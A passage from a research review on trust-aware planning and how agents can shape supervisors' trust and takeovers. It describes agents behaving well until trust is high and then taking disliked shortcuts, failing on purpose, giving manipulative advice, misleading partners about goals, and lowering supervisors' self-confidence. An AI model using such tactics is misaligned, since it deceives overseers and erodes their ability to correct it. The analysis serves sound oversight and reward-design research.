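Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that an agent that knows the costs can plan optimally by tracking their total instead of the whole history. Their practical algorithm, TermPG, estimates the costs and gives the policy the estimated total over recent steps as an input. In their tests on driving and small arcade-style games, it did significantly better than methods that simply penalize termination. But the agent can also infer from this input how much the supervisor will currently put up with. It can learn to behave well until the total is low and then take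 a shortcut that earns more reward but that she dislikes. This may be acceptable if the cost only measures discomfort, such as a passenger's dislike of hard braking. It is much worse if the cost stands for danger, because earlier smooth driving doesn't make a dangerous manoeuvre any safer.

A TerMDP supervisor also never forgets past events. In *Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts* (2023), Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues present a later model in which the influence of past events fades by a constant factor at each step. They suggest that the hidden quantity that builds up and fades could represent a user's trust in a recommender system, and they mention drivers who briefly take control of autonomous vehicles as another case where such a history matters. Their experiments, however, covered film recommendations.

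If the influence of goodwill fades by a tenth per step, goodwill worth −2 is worth only −0.7 ten steps later. The action of cost 2 then brings a 15% chance of termination, about midway between the 5% with fresh goodwill and the 27% with none. With such a supervisor, an agent does best to earn goodwill shortly before using it.

### When the incentive shrinks or disappears

If takeovers depend only on the current action, as RLIF's bound assumes, then *h* and *g* don't change with trust, so a gain in trust is worth nothing to the agent.

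The incentive is small when few risky tasks lie ahead. Suppose each easy task is a detour that reduces the agent's reward by a tenth of a takeover penalty. Ten detours reduce its reward as much as one takeover does. In the worked example, they also lower the expected number of takeovers by 0.25 per risky task. If trust then stays at 0.75, the agent gains overall only when more than four risky tasks follow. The incentive is also small for an agent that discounts future rewards heavily, or for one that meets a new supervisor at every task, since that supervisor has no record of the agent's behavior.

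Failures that the supervisor sees and remembers also reduce the incentive, though slowly. In the worked example, risky attempts succeed 60% of the time and failures count double, so each one she lets run adds 6 to α and 8 to β on average. Trust therefore drifts towards 6/14, or 0.43, whatever the agent did beforehand. The table uses these averages to compare an agent that began with ten easy successes to one that didn't.

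| Risky attempts she has let run | Trust after 10 easy successes | Trust without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

After ten risky attempts, the head start still makes a difference of 16 percentage points in the takeover rate. By then the supervisor has seen about four attempts fail.

If she sees none of the failures and counts every finished task as a success, trust rises instead, from 0.75 to 0.83 after ten risky attempts. Whether she notices failures therefore matters more than how harshly she judges them, because the double weight applies only to failures she notices.

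The Beta model also makes forgetting easy by using only one trust score for all tasks, so success with bottles counts fully towards trust with glasses. If the supervisor kept separate scores, easy successes would earn the agent little or no trust on the risky task, which would remove most of the incentive in the example.

### Lowering the supervisor's self-confidence

Lee and Moray's rule implies that takeovers can also be reduced without changing the supervisor's trust. The following is derived from Gao and Lee's equations, not from their observations.

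The supervisor takes over when

trust − self-confidence < −θ

Takeovers depend only on the difference between her trust and her self-confidence, so lowering her self-confidence by 0.1 has the same effect as raising her trust by 0.1. With trust at 0.6, self-confidence at 0.9 and θ at 0.27, the difference is −0.3 and she takes over. If her self-confidence falls to 0.8, the difference is −0.2 and she leaves the agent running. She takes over less often, although she trusts the agent no more than before.

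An agent could lower its supervisor's confidence in her own ability by choosing when to hand over control. In Gao and Lee's model of the plant, operators learn about their own ability only while in manual control. If the agent handed over only in the hardest situations, its supervisor would get a series of poor results and might conclude that she is bad at the task. This would benefit the agent only if the training process didn't penalize handovers that the agent starts, or penalized them less than takeovers.

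An agent that never hands over could have a similar effect. Operators' self-confidence in the plant experiment rose markedly when they used manual control, so a supervisor who gets no practice may never gain the confidence to step in. Her low self-confidence may be justified if her skills have faded. She is then right to leave an ordinary task to the agent, but less able to take over when it fails.

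A trainer who measured only trust would miss all of this. Trust could stay perfectly calibrated while takeovers fell.

### Fitting a supervisor model to data

To use any of these models for a real supervisor, a trainer has to estimate the numbers in them. Model-based Intervention Learning, or MILE, does this while it trains the robot. Korkmaz and Bıyık, in *MILE*, assume that the supervisor has to decide before she sees the robot's next action, so she compares what she would do with what she expects the robot to do:

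chance of a takeover = Φ(value of her action − expected value of the robot's action − *c*)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. *c* is high when taking over requires a lot of effort.

Trust enters the formula through the value she expects the robot's action to have. Suppose her own action is worth 3 and *c* is 1. If she expects the robot's action to be worth 1, she takes over 84% of the time. If she expects it to be worth 2.5, she takes over 31% of the time. The formula doesn't include what the robot is actually about to do.

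MILE trains two neural networks on a record of when the supervisor took over and what she did. One network is the robot's policy, and the other represents her expectations of the robot. Training adjusts both so that the formula predicts the steps at which she took over, and it also adjusts the policy towards the actions she took. The robot uses only the policy after training. After four rounds of training with MILE, a real robot arm fitted a block through a matching hole in 80% of attempts.

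Korkmaz and Bıyık argue that when people choose not to take over, the robot's actions must have been good enough. Their formula supports only the weaker conclusion that the supervisor expected the actions to be good enough. The two conclusions are equivalent if her expectations are accurate. In the simulations they were fairly accurate by design, because Korkmaz and Bıyık modelled the supervisor's expectations by training on the robot's actual behaviour. The simulations therefore don't show how well the method works when the supervisor's trust is unwarranted.

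The user study is more informative about real supervisors, but it had only ten participants, aged 20 to 28, who watched three runs of the robot and then supervised it. MILE's model predicted their takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds or a baseline that always predicted no takeover. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model uses only the immediate state. It therefore cannot represent a supervisor who relaxes over a string of successes, and a trainer would need to estimate that effect to work out the value of trust.

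TerMDP does include the history, and Tennenholtz and colleagues show that the agent can learn the hidden costs from steps without a termination as well as from terminations. They choose the costs that make the observed pattern most likely, and the possible error shrinks with the square root of the number of times the agent has tried an action in a given situation. The error shrinks more slowly if the chance of termination gets very close to 0 or 1, because a change in cost then hardly affects what the supervisor does. Under their worst-case bound, equally accurate estimates need about 25 times as many observations when the supervisor's chance of stopping the agent can fall to 1% as when it stays near 50%. So as an agent wins more trust, its trainers can learn less from takeovers about what would make its supervisor step in.

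TermPG deals with uncertain costs by training several estimates and using the lowest. This encourages the agent to try actions it knows little about, but it also tends to make the agent underestimate how much the supervisor will mind them.

None of these models is accurate enough to give a reliable figure for a particular supervisor. Guo and colleagues set the weights of 10 and 20 by hand for a simulation without human participants, and the result depends heavily on them. If a success added 2 to α instead of 10, ten easy successes would raise trust only to 0.58, and takeovers would fall to 0.42 instead of 0.25. With the original weights, a single success would raise trust to 0.75 if the supervisor started at α = β = 5 because she had seen little of the agent.

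Gao and Lee's model has more empirical support. Across four versions of the experiment, it accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how 24 people divided their time between automatic and manual control. But Gao and Lee chose some of the settings to fit the same data, so these figures don't measure how well the model would predict the behaviour of new operators. Pak notes that most research on trust in automation has used specialised tasks and highly trained people. Its results may not apply to someone reviewing code or sitting in a self-driving car.

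The data also give only a rough idea of how long trust lasts, which largely determines what it is worth to an agent. In one version of the experiment, Gao and Lee tried different values of *s*, the weight on new evidence. The fit was 79% at their chosen value of 0.5 and 77% at 1, where trust follows the latest perception immediately. It fell to 38% at 0, where trust ignores new evidence. A model in which trust never responds to evidence clearly describes these operators poorly, but it is very hard to tell from the experiment whether a good record protects an agent for one step or for several.

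## What planners do when they can influence trust

The previous calculations compared a few fixed ways of gaining trust. A planner with a trust model instead searches the possible sequences of actions and picks the one with the highest expected reward. Researchers have built several such planners, and robots using them have raised trust, lowered it, and misled people about the robots' abilities or goals.

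### Clearing the bottles first

Because the table-clearing robot of Chen and colleagues can't observe trust, it holds a probability for each of seven trust levels and updates these probabilities after every object. Its trust dynamics model is

new trust = *a* × old trust + *b* + noise

where *a* and *b* depend on what just happened, such as a success with a bottle or a takeover at the glass. The trust-behaviour model has two steps. It first converts trust into *p*, the person's estimate of the robot's chance of success with the object, using a separate curve for each kind of object. It then gives the chance that she leaves the robot alone as

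S(*p* × reward for success + (1 − *p*) × reward for failure)

where S is the logistic function. The rewards belong to the team, and the participants knew them:

| | Bottle | Can of fish | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The order of the objects matters because trust affects a person's decision about the glass much more than her decision about a bottle. If she thinks the robot succeeds 60% of the time, the formula gives a 14% chance that she leaves it alone with the glass. If she thinks it succeeds 90% of the time, the chance is 86%. For a bottle, the same change only moves the chance from 65% to 71%. The robot can therefore build trust by starting with bottles, which she will probably let it handle even when she trusts it little, so that she is more likely to leave it alone with the glass later.

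To fit the model, Chen and colleagues recruited 231 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and used the data from 222. Each participant watched a video of the robot reaching for an object, chose whether to take over, saw the outcome and rated their trust from 1 to 7 on four questions. The robot always succeeded in one round of data collection and often failed in the other. Trust rose after successes, fell after failures, and stayed level or dropped slightly after takeovers. Failures lowered trust more when it was high.

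A model in which behaviour depended on trust fitted the data slightly better than one in which it didn't (log-likelihoods of −153.37 and −156.40), but the first model had more parameters to adjust.

The experiment then compared a robot using this planner with one that ignored trust and went for the largest reward first, starting with the glass. The trust-aware robot moved the three bottles, then the can, then the glass. Its takeover rate was lower, by the amount shown in the table.

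| Test | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|
| Online videos, 201 people | 54% lower | 31% lower |
| Real robot, 20 people | 100% lower | 71% lower |

The team's total score was also significantly higher in both tests, although the second had only ten people in each condition.

The robot never failed in either test, so every takeover was unnecessary and the lower takeover rate was justified. But the tests can't show that the method reduces takeovers only when the robot deserves trust. The glass came last, so participants had to decide whether to intervene before they had seen the robot handle it. Watching the robot handle the bottles and the can would have reassured them just as much if it had been about to drop the glass.

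Average trust did not differ significantly between the two conditions, even though takeovers did. Chen and colleagues think this is partly because early successes raise trust more than late ones. People who let the other robot start with the glass saw an impressive success early, which made up for other people's takeovers. A trainer who compared only average trust ratings would have missed the planner's influence, because the planner changed how much the robot had already demonstrated before it reached for the glass.

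### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues then computed plans for a robot that fails with the glass 90% of the time, using a simulation based on the fitted model and no new participants. The team now does best if the person takes over at the glass, and the planner makes that more likely by starting with the glass, before the person has seen any successes.

In a second version, the robot could also fail deliberately with any object, and clearing a bottle earned only 0.3 points instead of 1. The robot first reaches for the can to find out how much the person trusts it. If she takes over, her trust is already low and the robot has no need to reduce it. If she lets it continue, the robot deliberately fails with the bottles to lower her trust, so that she will probably stop it when it reaches for the glass.

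Over 10,000 simulated runs, this planner scored −1.36 on average. A planner that maximised trust instead of team reward scored −1.65. It too started with the glass, partly because the person was most likely to stop the robot then and so would not see it fail. If she didn't stop it, an early failure would reduce her trust less than a later one.

The lower reward for bottles makes deliberate failure much cheaper. When the robot would drop the glass nine times in ten, leaving it alone with the glass is worth

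0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−9) = −7.8

and a takeover is worth 0. Failing with three bottles costs 0.9 points at the reduced reward. That pays off if it raises the chance of a takeover at the glass by at least 12 percentage points. At the original reward the three failures would cost 3 points and would have to raise the chance by 38 points. This is a rough estimate that ignores the can and assumes the person lets the robot attempt every bottle, but it suggests that deliberate failure is worthwhile only when the tasks the robot spoils matter little.

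### How the reward sets the direction

The robot lowers trust in this simulation because the team loses points for a broken glass but not for a takeover. If a trainer kept the same robot, people and trust model but made RLIF's penalty of −1 per takeover the only reward, being left alone with the glass would be worth 0 and a takeover −1. The planner would therefore favour being left alone. It would score better by clearing the bottles first to build trust and reaching for the glass last, and it would then drop the glass nine times in ten.

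| What the reward counts | Left alone with the glass | Takeover | What the planner gains from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team points, as in the experiment | −7.8 | 0 | Less trust |
| Takeovers only | 0 | −1 | More trust |
| Team points plus a takeover penalty of 1 | −7.8 | −1 | Less trust |
| Team points, but nobody records broken glasses | 0.3 | 0 | More trust |

The last row has no takeover penalty. The planner still gains from trust the robot doesn't deserve, because the training process counts the rare successes but not the failures.

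The third row looks safe only because this robot is so bad with glasses. For a robot that succeeds with probability *p*, being left alone is worth 3*p* − 9(1 − *p*), or 12*p* − 9. If each takeover costs *K*, the planner gains from being left alone whenever

*p* > (9 − *K*) / 12

With no takeover penalty, the planner's threshold is 0.75, the same as for a person who cares only about points. A penalty of 3 lowers it to 0.5. A robot that succeeds 60% of the time would then try to win enough trust to be left alone, which would lose the team an average of 1.8 points per glass. At a penalty of 9, the planner seeks to be left alone however clumsy the robot is.

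### Asking for help

A robot can also avoid a takeover by handing over the task before the person intervenes. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) studies a simulated robot that collects objects from grocery shelves. The robot succeeds with 97% of the objects that are easy to reach and 75% of those behind obstacles. The team earns 3 points if the robot collects an object alone, 1 if it asks for help, 0 if the supervisor takes over unasked and −4 if the robot fails.

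Mangalindan and colleagues used the behaviour of 33 college students to estimate a model with two levels of trust. Supervisors let the robot attempt 94% of the hard objects when trust was high and 43% when it was low. Under the planner's best policy, the robot never asks for help with easy objects, and it attempts hard ones alone only if the probability that trust is high exceeds about 0.73.

In a second experiment, 18 people each worked with this robot and with one that never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other. The trust-aware robot's average trust score on a questionnaire was also higher, at 50.7 against 44.9. Both robots were equally good at collecting objects, but the trust-aware one avoided some failures by asking for help with some of the hard ones, so part of the extra trust may have been warranted.

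The robot seems to ask for help at low trust because asking earns more points immediately, although Mangalindan and colleagues describe these requests as a way to build trust. By their figures, an attempt at a hard object that the supervisor doesn't stop is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average, and asking is worth 1. Attempting is better only if she leaves the robot alone at least 80% of the time, which happens in the fitted model when the probability of high trust reaches 0.73. A robot that looked only one step ahead would switch from asking to attempting at almost exactly the same point as this policy, so the policy is mostly a response to trust and involves little planning to change trust.

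The comparison also left out a robot that always asks for help with hard objects. The study's estimates imply that such a robot would score about 76 on average over the 40 trials, so some of the advantage over the robot that never asked may come simply from asking more often.

The fitted model conflicts with the bottles-first strategy in one respect. In the model, success with an easy object never restored low trust, whereas success with a hard one restored it 64% of the time. If that held generally, an agent could recover a supervisor's trust only by succeeding at something difficult, which is better evidence of its ability than success at a trivial task. The estimate for hard objects is imprecise because participants seldom reached the low-trust state. Its standard error is 0.27, compared with 0.09 for easy objects. Chen and colleagues' participants did come to trust the robot more after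 it moved bottles, and it is unclear from the two studies which pattern is more common.

Asking for help with a hard object restored low trust an estimated 13% of the time, but the error was larger than the estimate. In the related model from *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, trust also rises after requests for help. It falls after takeovers, so one takeover makes the next more likely, which gives a planner a further reason to avoid them.

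A request for help is useful to the supervisor when it shows where the robot is likely to fail, but here the requests also depended on her trust. The robot was equally likely to fail with a hard object at either trust level, but it attempted these objects alone when she was least likely to stop it. This is reasonable under the reward, because a 75% success rate makes an attempt worth more than a takeover. If the reward penalized takeovers but not failures, the same policy would choose the moments when she was least likely to prevent a failure.

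### Driving trust down to use it in reverse

Guo and colleagues showed that a planner can profit from low trust even when the robot's advice is good. In their simulated search of 15 buildings, the robot's partner follows its advice on protective gear with a probability equal to her trust. They compared two trust-behaviour models for what she does the rest of the time:

- Under the *disuse* model, she ignores the robot and relies on the intelligence report she received before the mission.
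- Under the *reverse psychology* model, she does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

A reverse-psychology partner with a trust of 0.1 is as easy to steer as one with a trust of 0.9. At 0.1, the robot can recommend the wrong action, and nine times in ten she will take the right one. A trust of 0.5 is the worst case for the robot, because she is then equally likely to take either action, whatever it recommends.

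The planner therefore moves trust away from the middle. Trust falls faster than it rises because the Beta model gives failures twice the weight of successes. The computed policy engages in what Guo and colleagues call manipulation. It gives bad advice when trust is low or neutral, which lowers trust further and makes the next piece of bad advice more effective.

It disappears under the disuse model, because a partner who ignores the robot falls back on worse information, so the robot does better if she trusts it. When Guo and colleagues had the planner treat the intelligence report as the more accurate source, low trust became more valuable than high trust, as it did for the robot that drops glasses. A planner rewarded for mission performance gains from trust when the robot has better information than its partner, and from distrust when the robot has worse information.

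To correct the manipulation, the researchers added a bonus to the task reward for each action that gains trust. The bonus shrinks over the mission, from about 30 points at the first building to less than 0.1 at the last. For comparison, the penalty for entering a building with a threat inside is 49 points larger without the gear than with it. With the bonus, the robot gives honest advice in most situations while several buildings remain. The manipulation returns at the last building because the bonus is almost zero and the partner's future trust no longer matters.

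The table shows average mission scores and final trust for a robot with accurate sensors that assumes its partner uses reverse psychology. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Starting trust | What the partner really does when she doesn't follow the advice | Task reward only | With the trust bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | The opposite | −768, trust 0.22 | −833, trust 0.35 |
| 0.33 | Uses her own information | −809, trust 0.22 | −763, trust 0.35 |
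| 0.67 | The opposite | −798, trust 0.60 | −801, trust 0.63 |
| 0.67 | Uses her own information | −716, trust 0.60 | −698, trust 0.63 |

The bonus lowers the team's score by 65 points in the first row, where the robot's assumption is correct and manipulation works. It raises the score in the second row, where the assumption is wrong and bad advice wastes the robot's better information. When trust starts high, the bonus lowers the score only slightly. Guo and colleagues cite research that found reverse psychology between people, but their own study had no participants, so it's unknown how often people treat a robot this way. If it's rare, the robot's assumption is more likely to be wrong, and honest advice is the better policy even by the mission score.

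In the simulation, the robot earns the "trust gain" bonus when its recommendation matches whether a threat was actually there, regardless of what its partner believes. Within the simulation, this has the same effect as rewarding an increase in her trust, because she always finds out whether there was a threat, and her trust rises after every correct recommendation and falls after every wrong one.

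In most real work, some wrong answers go unnoticed. A bonus for a measured rise in trust would then reward the agent for a wrong answer that the person believed, while a bonus for correct answers would not. (Potential-based trust rewards, in which such payments cancel out over an episode, are a special case.) The correction Guo and colleagues report therefore depends on knowing whether each recommendation was correct. A trainer needs this information to use the bonus as they defined it, but could use the same information to reward correct work directly.

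### Misleading a partner about the robot's goal

In the experiments described so far, the robot and the person shared a reward. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, drop that assumption. Their robot knows both its own objective and the person's, but the person has to infer the robot's objective from its actions. They define "trust" more narrowly than an expectation of good work, as the person's assumption that the robot isn't choosing its actions to influence her.

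The first example is a calculation about setting a table. A person and a robot both want plates on the table, but each would rather the other carried them. In each of two rounds, both can bring up to two plates. Each gains a point for every plate on the table and loses points for its own effort, which grows with the square of the number it carries.

If the robot and the person each know how hard carrying is for the other, the robot carries all four plates and scores 2.4, while the person scores 4. If she trusts the robot, it scores higher by bringing one plate in the first round and then stopping. She concludes that carrying is hard for it and brings two plates herself. The robot's score rises to 2.8, hers falls to 2, and the table has three plates instead of four.

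A person who suspects the robot of trying to influence her can resist that influence only if she is already fairly sure that carrying is easy for it. If she starts out very uncertain, the robot can still persuade her to help by carrying a single plate.

In the second example, a simulated person and robot push a table to a target. The planner that models her as trusting begins by pulling the table away from the target. She infers that the robot gives high priority to saving effort, so she does more of the pushing. This lowered both the robot's total cost and hers compared with two other planners.

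The result for her may depend on her initial estimate of the robot's effort cost. The simulated people began with an estimate between 0.05 and 0.15, while the true value averaged 5. Pulling the table the wrong way was misleading about where the robot wanted it to go, but it moved their estimate of the effort cost toward the true value. The tactic also relied on the person learning from the robot's behaviour. With simulated people who didn't learn, the robot wasted effort pulling the table away and could do worse than with the other planners.

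Losey and Sadigh then tested the idea on ten volunteers who balanced a simulated pendulum together with a robot. In one condition the robot always helped. In the other it used a tactic based on the trusting model, deliberately unbalancing the pendulum at the start so that the person would do more of the balancing. People did do more, but the pendulum spent significantly less time upright. On a seven-point scale, agreement that the robot's goal was to keep the pendulum upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45, even though this was one of its goals, along with getting the person involved.

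The participants did not feel confused. They rated their understanding of the robot at 5.45 with the helpful robot and 5.05 with the other, not a significant difference. Asking supervisors whether they understand an agent is therefore a weak check on whether it has misled them.

The robot in this study provoked something like a takeover, whereas an agent with a takeover penalty would try to prevent one. Losey and Sadigh had a good use in mind, since patients who practise with a rehabilitation robot can come to rely on it too much. But the planner found the misleading action because it raised the robot's reward, and a different reward would lead it to mislead people in a different direction.

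A robot can have reason to withhold information even from a person who shares its objective. *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (2023) analyses such teams when the person doesn't know the robot's internal state. Withholding information is sometimes the best policy for the team, because either the interaction is short or the person learns slowly. In short interactions, users scored higher with the robots that withheld information and rated them about as highly as the transparent ones.

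### Trust as a requirement in its own right

Some planners put trust into the objective instead of treating it as a means to a better score. Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, plan routes for a self-driving car whose driver can take over at any time. Along the way the car may meet a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck. One task specification requires the car to

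1. visit three intersections in a given order,
2. never let the driver's trust drop to the lowest of seven levels, and
3. arrive with at least a 50% probability that her trust is at one of the top two levels.

The planner maximises the probability of meeting all three conditions. It has no other reward.

In a driving simulator, 21 people each rode two routes chosen this way and two shortest routes. The trust-aware routes met the specification 85% of the time and the shortest routes 77.5%. Average trust on the seven-point scale was 4.60 for the trust-aware routes and 4.39 for the shortest routes. Repeated successes with the same kind of incident didn't always raise trust, and drivers whose trust had stayed low for a long time seldom regained it.

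The specification requires a certain level of trust whether or not the car deserves it, so a car that handles trucks badly has to reach the same level as one that handles them well. Because the planner controls the route, it can change which incidents the driver sees. It could meet the specification by avoiding trucks, and the driver would then arrive with high trust in the car without having seen its main weakness. Yu, Dong and colleagues don't report that this happened, but nothing in the objective would discourage it.

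A more recent planner weighs trust against influence. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, consider a self-driving car that repeatedly merges in front of the same human driver. If the driver learns that the car always gives way, she stops letting it in. Earlier planners kept their influence over her by behaving unpredictably, which made people uncomfortable. The BAIT planner estimates how defensive she believes the car to be and minimises

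*w* × influence cost + (1 − *w*) × trust cost

subject to a strict limit on how badly the merge itself may go. The influence cost is high when she thinks the car is easy to exploit. The trust cost is high when the car moves erratically. In tests that included a user study and real vehicles, the car merged about as well as under the unpredictable planners, and users trusted it significantly more.

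Neither term measures whether the driver is right about the car. The influence cost leads the car to discourage her from believing that it will yield, even if it will, and the trust cost measures how predictable its movements are. She is another road user, not a supervisor, so if she is mistaken, she mainly loses a place in the queue. The same objective would be harder to defend if her beliefs determined whether she stopped a dangerous manoeuvre.

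### When influencing trust improves calibration

Chen and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that a robot should influence people's trust to match what the robot can do. Their first experiment supports this argument, because participants underestimated the robot and clearing the bottles first gave them a reason to revise that view. A robot that doesn't model trust still affects it. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) likewise argues for aligning trust with a system's capabilities instead of always trying to increase it.

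The defence holds only if calibrating trust increases the agent's reward, which it doesn't under most of the rewards described so far. As the glass example shows, the reward has to count the full harm of failures that the supervisor doesn't stop, and it must not penalise a takeover by more than the burden on the people involved. The penalties must also reflect what the person cares about. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) examines robots whose reward differs from their human partner's, and tests a strategy in which the robot adapts its reward to match.

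The planner also needs an accurate estimate of how reliable the robot is. If it uses a success rate of 95% with glasses when the true rate is 10%, it will build trust, even though an accurate estimate would have led it to do the opposite under the same reward. Zahedi and Sreedharan acknowledge that their planner assumes a correct model of the task, which is why they consider complete trust acceptable. Where the model may be wrong, they suggest adding a small probability of failure whenever nobody is watching, with a large penalty and a rapid loss of trust if it happens. Depending on the numbers, this could stop the robot from seeking complete trust. The designer still has to choose that probability, and can't learn it from the supervisor, who doesn't observe the robot at those times.

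Even with the right reward and an accurate estimate, the planner can gain by making the person's trust less accurate. If a robot succeeds with 80% of glasses, leaving it alone with one is worth 0.6 points to the team, so every takeover is a small loss. In Chen and colleagues' behaviour model, a person who correctly believes the robot succeeds 80% of the time still takes over 35% of the time, because people in the model don't always choose the better option. If the robot can make her believe it succeeds 95% of the time, she takes over only 8% of the time and the team scores more. The planner therefore gains from making her overconfident in this robot, though it would gain from making her too pessimistic about one that succeeds 70% of the time.

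The exaggeration does no harm on this one task, but it becomes harmful when the stakes change. Suppose the next glass is an heirloom, and breaking it loses 30 points instead of 9. The robot should leave it alone. A person who correctly estimates the robot's success rate would let it try only 3% of the time, but one who believes the rate is 95% would let it try 79% of the time. A planner whose predictions included the heirloom would take this into account, but one trained only on ordinary glasses would not.

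A designer who wants calibrated trust has to reward it separately from the task. *CRiDiT* (2026) subtracts an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness from an estimate of the person's trust, and counts trust as calibrated while this gap stays within a chosen threshold in either direction. Penalizing the size of the gap would discourage both overconfidence and excessive caution. But the estimate of trustworthiness must come from checked results. If it came from the takeover rate, an agent that won unwarranted trust would be taken over less often and appear more trustworthy, so the gap would seem to close.

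Both estimates also have to be specific to the task. The robot that fails with bottles on purpose makes the person's trust in it with glasses more accurate, but it does so by giving her false evidence about bottles, which it can handle well. A single trust score would not show that she now trusts it too little with bottles. If she went on to use the robot only for bottles, she would take over needlessly.

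There are more honest ways to lower trust than failing on purpose. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) lists several, including showing people the conditions under which a robot may fail, moving in ways that show what it can't do, and stating its limits. Chen and colleagues used deliberate failure because their robot arm could not talk. With a warning light at the glass, the robot would not need to fail with any bottles, and the person would still have an accurate view of how well it handles them.

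A planner would use such a warning light only if a human takeover at the glass increased the robot's expected reward. If the reward only penalized takeovers, the warning would lower the expected reward, so the planner would leave the light off.

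## Trust gained through words, explanations and displays of confidence

The table-clearing robot had to move several other objects before the person would leave it alone with the wine glass. In Chen and colleagues' model, raising her estimate of its success with the glass from 60% to 90% raises the chance that she leaves it alone from 14% to 86%. A robot that can talk could get the same increase just by claiming a 90% success rate, if she believes it.

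### What each display changes

In the formula for the takeover rate, a display changes either the supervisor's trust *T* or her chance of stopping the current attempt, which is *h* if the attempt would fail and *g* if it is sound. It does not change the agent's failure rate *f*.

| Display | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | *h* and *g* for this attempt, because she expects it to succeed |
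| Fluent explanation | Mainly *h*, because a flawed attempt looks sound |
| Smooth motion | *h*, because she doesn't notice that the robot is stuck |
| Silence about doubt | *h*, because nothing prompts her to look more closely |
| Apology after an error | *T*, which falls less than it otherwise would |

The entry for smooth motion is an inference from Teegavarapu and colleagues' finding that people step in when progress stalls.

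In the Beta model of trust, a robot at a trust of 0.75 needs six successes to make up for one failure. If an apology halved the weight of the failure, the robot would need only three, even though it would fail just as often as before.

An agent's words can also affect the supervisor's confidence in their own judgment. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who had disagreed with an AI switched to its answer 81.8% of the time when they were least sure of their own and 35.9% of the time when they were most sure.

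### A robot that looked the wrong way

Krantz, Balkenius and Johansson (2022), in *Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots*, showed 227 people online videos of a humanoid robot being presented with an object. The robot turned its head towards the object in one version and in a random direction in the faulty version. Each person rated their trust in the robot from 0 to 100 twice, first from a photograph and then after watching one of the videos.

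In the first experiment, with 110 people, the robot then recited some facts about the object in a recorded voice, without mentioning where it had looked. Trust did not differ significantly between the robot with the faulty gaze and the normal one (p = 0.179). In the second experiment, with 117 people, the robot stayed silent, and the faulty gaze lowered trust significantly. People also rated the talking robot with the faulty gaze as more intelligent than the silent robot that looked the right way (3.93 against 3.31).

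Krantz and colleagues conclude that speech almost entirely removed the loss of trust. That would be bad for a supervisor, because a robot looking away from the object it is handling is a useful warning sign.

The evidence for this is weaker than the headline result suggests. Speech and silence were tested in separate experiments with different cover stories. Participants in the speech experiment were told that the robot would answer children's questions in a classroom and that the study compared voices. Those in the silent experiment were told that it was reporting what it saw to an operator, a job in which looking the wrong way matters much more. The talking robot also recited facts about the right object, which is some evidence that it had recognised the object, so participants may have been right not to mind its gaze. The paper reports no direct test of whether the loss of trust was smaller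 with speech, and because nobody could stop the robot, the effect on takeovers is unknown.

### Explanations from a robot with a faulty camera

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, measured participants' decisions as well as their trust. Participants searched simulated buildings with a robot that scanned each one first and declared it safe or dangerous. They chose whether to put on protective gear before entering. Putting it on took time, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal and sent the team back to the start. When participants went in, they learned whether the robot had been right.

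One robot was always right. The other had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so it sometimes called a dangerous building safe. It was wrong about one time in six, though *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023), which describes a version of the study with four types of explanation, puts its accuracy at 80%. The robots gave their decision alone, or added a confidence level (such as 78%) or a report of what each sensor had detected. The analysis covered 140 people, each of whom worked with one robot for three missions of eight buildings.

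| Robot and message | Trust (1 to 7) | Advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, decision only | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% |
| Faulty, with confidence level | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% |
| Faulty, with sensor report | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% |
| Always right, decision only | 6.39 | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Always right, with confidence level | 6.18 | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| Always right, with sensor report | 6.57 | 93.0% | 93.0% |

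When both robots stated their confidence, people trusted the faulty one almost exactly as much as the perfect one. Judged by trust alone, this looks like poor calibration.

Their decisions, by contrast, were more often correct when the robot gave a confidence level. If rejecting the robot's advice counts as a takeover, and the robot was wrong in one decision out of six, the averages in the table are enough to work out *h* and *g*. When the robot gave only its decision, people overrode about 43% of the wrong advice and 22% of the right advice. When it also gave a confidence level, they overrode about 72% of the wrong advice and only 4% of the right advice. Takeovers fell from 26% to 15% of decisions, and unprevented failures fell from about 9% to 5%. These figures are rough because restarted missions changed the mix of buildings. The rise in correct decisions was statistically significant,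 but the change in how often people followed the faulty robot was not.

The confidence level helped because it sometimes signaled the robot's errors. When the camera missed a gunman, another sensor sometimes disagreed with it, and the robot's calculated confidence dropped. Participants could learn to put on the gear whenever the number was low. The perfect robot had no errors to signal, and the explanations made no significant difference.

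The trust ratings may also partly reflect how well the participants themselves did. Gurney and colleagues found that participants who made more correct choices rated the same scripted robot as more benevolent and as having more integrity. This study's data showed no clear link between correct choices and ratings of the robot's ability, which are the ratings in the table, but only 78 people had answered all the ability questions.

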